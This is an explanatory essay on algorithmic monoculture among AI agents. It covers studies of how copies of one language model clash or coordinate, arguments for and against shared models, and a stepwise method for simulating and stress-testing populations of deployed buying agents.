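Similarity helps when agents have to make the same choice. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a disease. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others received a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

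| Goal | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies were much better than people at making the same choice, and much worse at making different ones. An evaluator who tested only pairs of different models would expect clashes 8% of the time, but copies in deployment would clash more than three times as often. Two buying agents might have this problem if they need to order from different suppliers because neither supplier can fill both orders.

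The models seemed to understand the task, since their written reasoning often mentioned choosing something obscure. But two copies tend to think of the same obscure answer. Random choice would make clashes less likely, because two agents that each pick randomly among $n$ answers clash with probability $1/n$. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, copies clashed only 12% of the time.

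Other changes helped less. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced clashes by only two percentage points. Personas based on the human participants made copies behave somewhat more like people, but they still clashed significantly more often than people did.

Identical agents struggle to divide roles. Suppose two copies receive the same information and must choose different suppliers from a list of two. If each picks the first supplier with probability $p$, they differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. Two agents with different habits could succeed every time. *The Symmetry Trap* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues) proves that training may not fix this. When agents share weights, the usual training methods preserve their symmetry and often lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone.

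A difference in what the agents see can break the symmetry. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told copies of 13 models that the other players ran on the same model, then had them play one-shot games without communicating. Scores ran from -1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard equilibrium. When two players had to choose different actions, several small open-weight models scored below -0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have given the stronger models a way to divide the roles.

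Success in pairs didn't carry over to teams. Sinishaw and colleagues tested the 11 open-weight models in groups of four to six, and most scores fell below 0 when each agent had three possible actions. They left out GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash because of the cost, so it's unclear whether stronger models would also score poorly in teams.

### Is it bad if everyone uses the same model?

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain kind. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the usual objections to it are weaker than they look. Their main example is hiring, and their arguments apply only partly to agents that interact.

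Hedden and Raghavan argue that, contrary to a common worry, a person rejected by one employer won't necessarily be rejected by all the others that share its algorithm, because the number of jobs is fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. The next firm has to choose from whoever remains, so a runner-up at the first firm can still get hired.

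This reply works for some failures of buying agents. If manufacturers need a fixed number of parts and all their agents wrongly distrust one seller, other sellers gain what that seller loses. But the number of panic orders or collapsed deals isn't fixed. In the earlier example, the average number of panic orders was 50 whatever the correlation, and correlation mattered because a supplier can absorb 50 but not 1,000. If the damage grows with the square of the number of panic orders, a correlation of 0.3 makes the expected damage 6.6 times as large as with independent agents. If each panic order adds the same damage, correlation doesn't change the expected total.

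*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) draws a similar distinction. If farms use different models, each farm still suffers from its own model's errors, but the farms' combined pollution may do less harm because fewer farms err in the same direction.

Another objection is that many algorithms contain more information than one. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a single algorithm can combine them. In their hiring simulations, firms that shared the average of many independent estimates chose slightly better candidates than firms that each used their own estimate, and both did better than firms that shared one ordinary estimate. Combining models could also help buying agents make fewer mistakes. But they would all still make the remaining ones at the same moment, and models from different companies share too many errors for averaging to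 remove them all.

Hedden and Raghavan also expect market forces to limit the harm, because a firm can gain an advantage by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Market forces are less effective when the harm falls on others. Each manufacturer has a reason to use the most capable buying agent, even if everyone would be safer with more variety. Ross and colleagues warn of this problem too.

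The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling also applies well to deployed agents that are near-copies. A shared algorithm may stop trying an option after early bad luck, so nobody learns that the option was good. Hedden and Raghavan prove that separate groups, each learning from its own experience, are more likely to identify the better of two options in the long run. The proof assumes that any number of people can choose the same option, which is false for job candidates but often true for suppliers. If 1,000 buying agents share their records and a good new supplier delivers its first two orders late, all of them may avoid it from then on.

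They also argue, in defence of monoculture, that a fault in a single shared algorithm is easier to find and correct, and this applies to interacting agents too. Sharing a model is therefore not bad in itself, and the copies that clash over suppliers may also agree most easily on a contract format.

### How to choose the population

The company can settle the question with two separate tests.

1. Decide whether joint failure matters. If the harm from 1,000 mistakes is just 1,000 times the harm from one, the company doesn't need to simulate the whole deployment to estimate the average harm. If the agents compete for limited stock, move prices or learn from one another, it does.

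2. Estimate which models the deployed agents will use. The answer depends on the market. Kohli's sources gave one provider 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, but gave the largest provider only 40% of business spending on models in December 2025, followed by 27%, 21% and 12%. For buying agents, the business figures are the better starting point. Products with different names may run on the same model, and Tieman and Markou warn that counting providers or model families can overstate variety, so the company should also measure how similarly the agents behave.

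3. Fill the first test in those proportions. Let $H$ be the probability that two randomly chosen agents run on the same model. If $\rho_s$ is the correlation between agents on the same model and $\rho_d$ the correlation between agents on different models, the average correlation is
$$\bar\rho = H\rho_s + (1-H)\rho_d.$$
The business shares give an $H$ of about 0.29, treating each provider as one model. With correlations of 0.65 and 0.39, borrowed from the studies of medical personas and of judges, the average is 0.47. Ten equally common models would give 0.42, which is hardly different. But a fault in the most common model would affect 40% of the agents in the first case and only 10% in the second, so the proportions still matter.

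4. Copy what the agents share besides their models, such as prompts, news sources, spending rules and the time of day at which they order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends assembling the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds. The company should repeat the test with, for example, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, to see whether the outcome changes with size.

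5. Look for rare joint failures directly. If all the agents panic in one week out of 67, the company would need about 200 simulated weeks for a 95% chance of seeing it once. It is quicker to create the conditions on purpose, by giving every agent the same false report of a shortage, and then by making one provider's model fail. The company should report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and count each simulated market as one observation, however many agents it contains.

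6. Run the second test with a varied population of held-out partners, and keep its score separate. An agent that does well in the first test but badly in the second depends on the current mix of models, which can change. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users switching between agents and found a significant risk that the population would settle into a state that is bad for everyone. If an agent does well with varied partners but fails among copies of itself, the company could give the copies different roles, suppliers or ordering days before it releases them.
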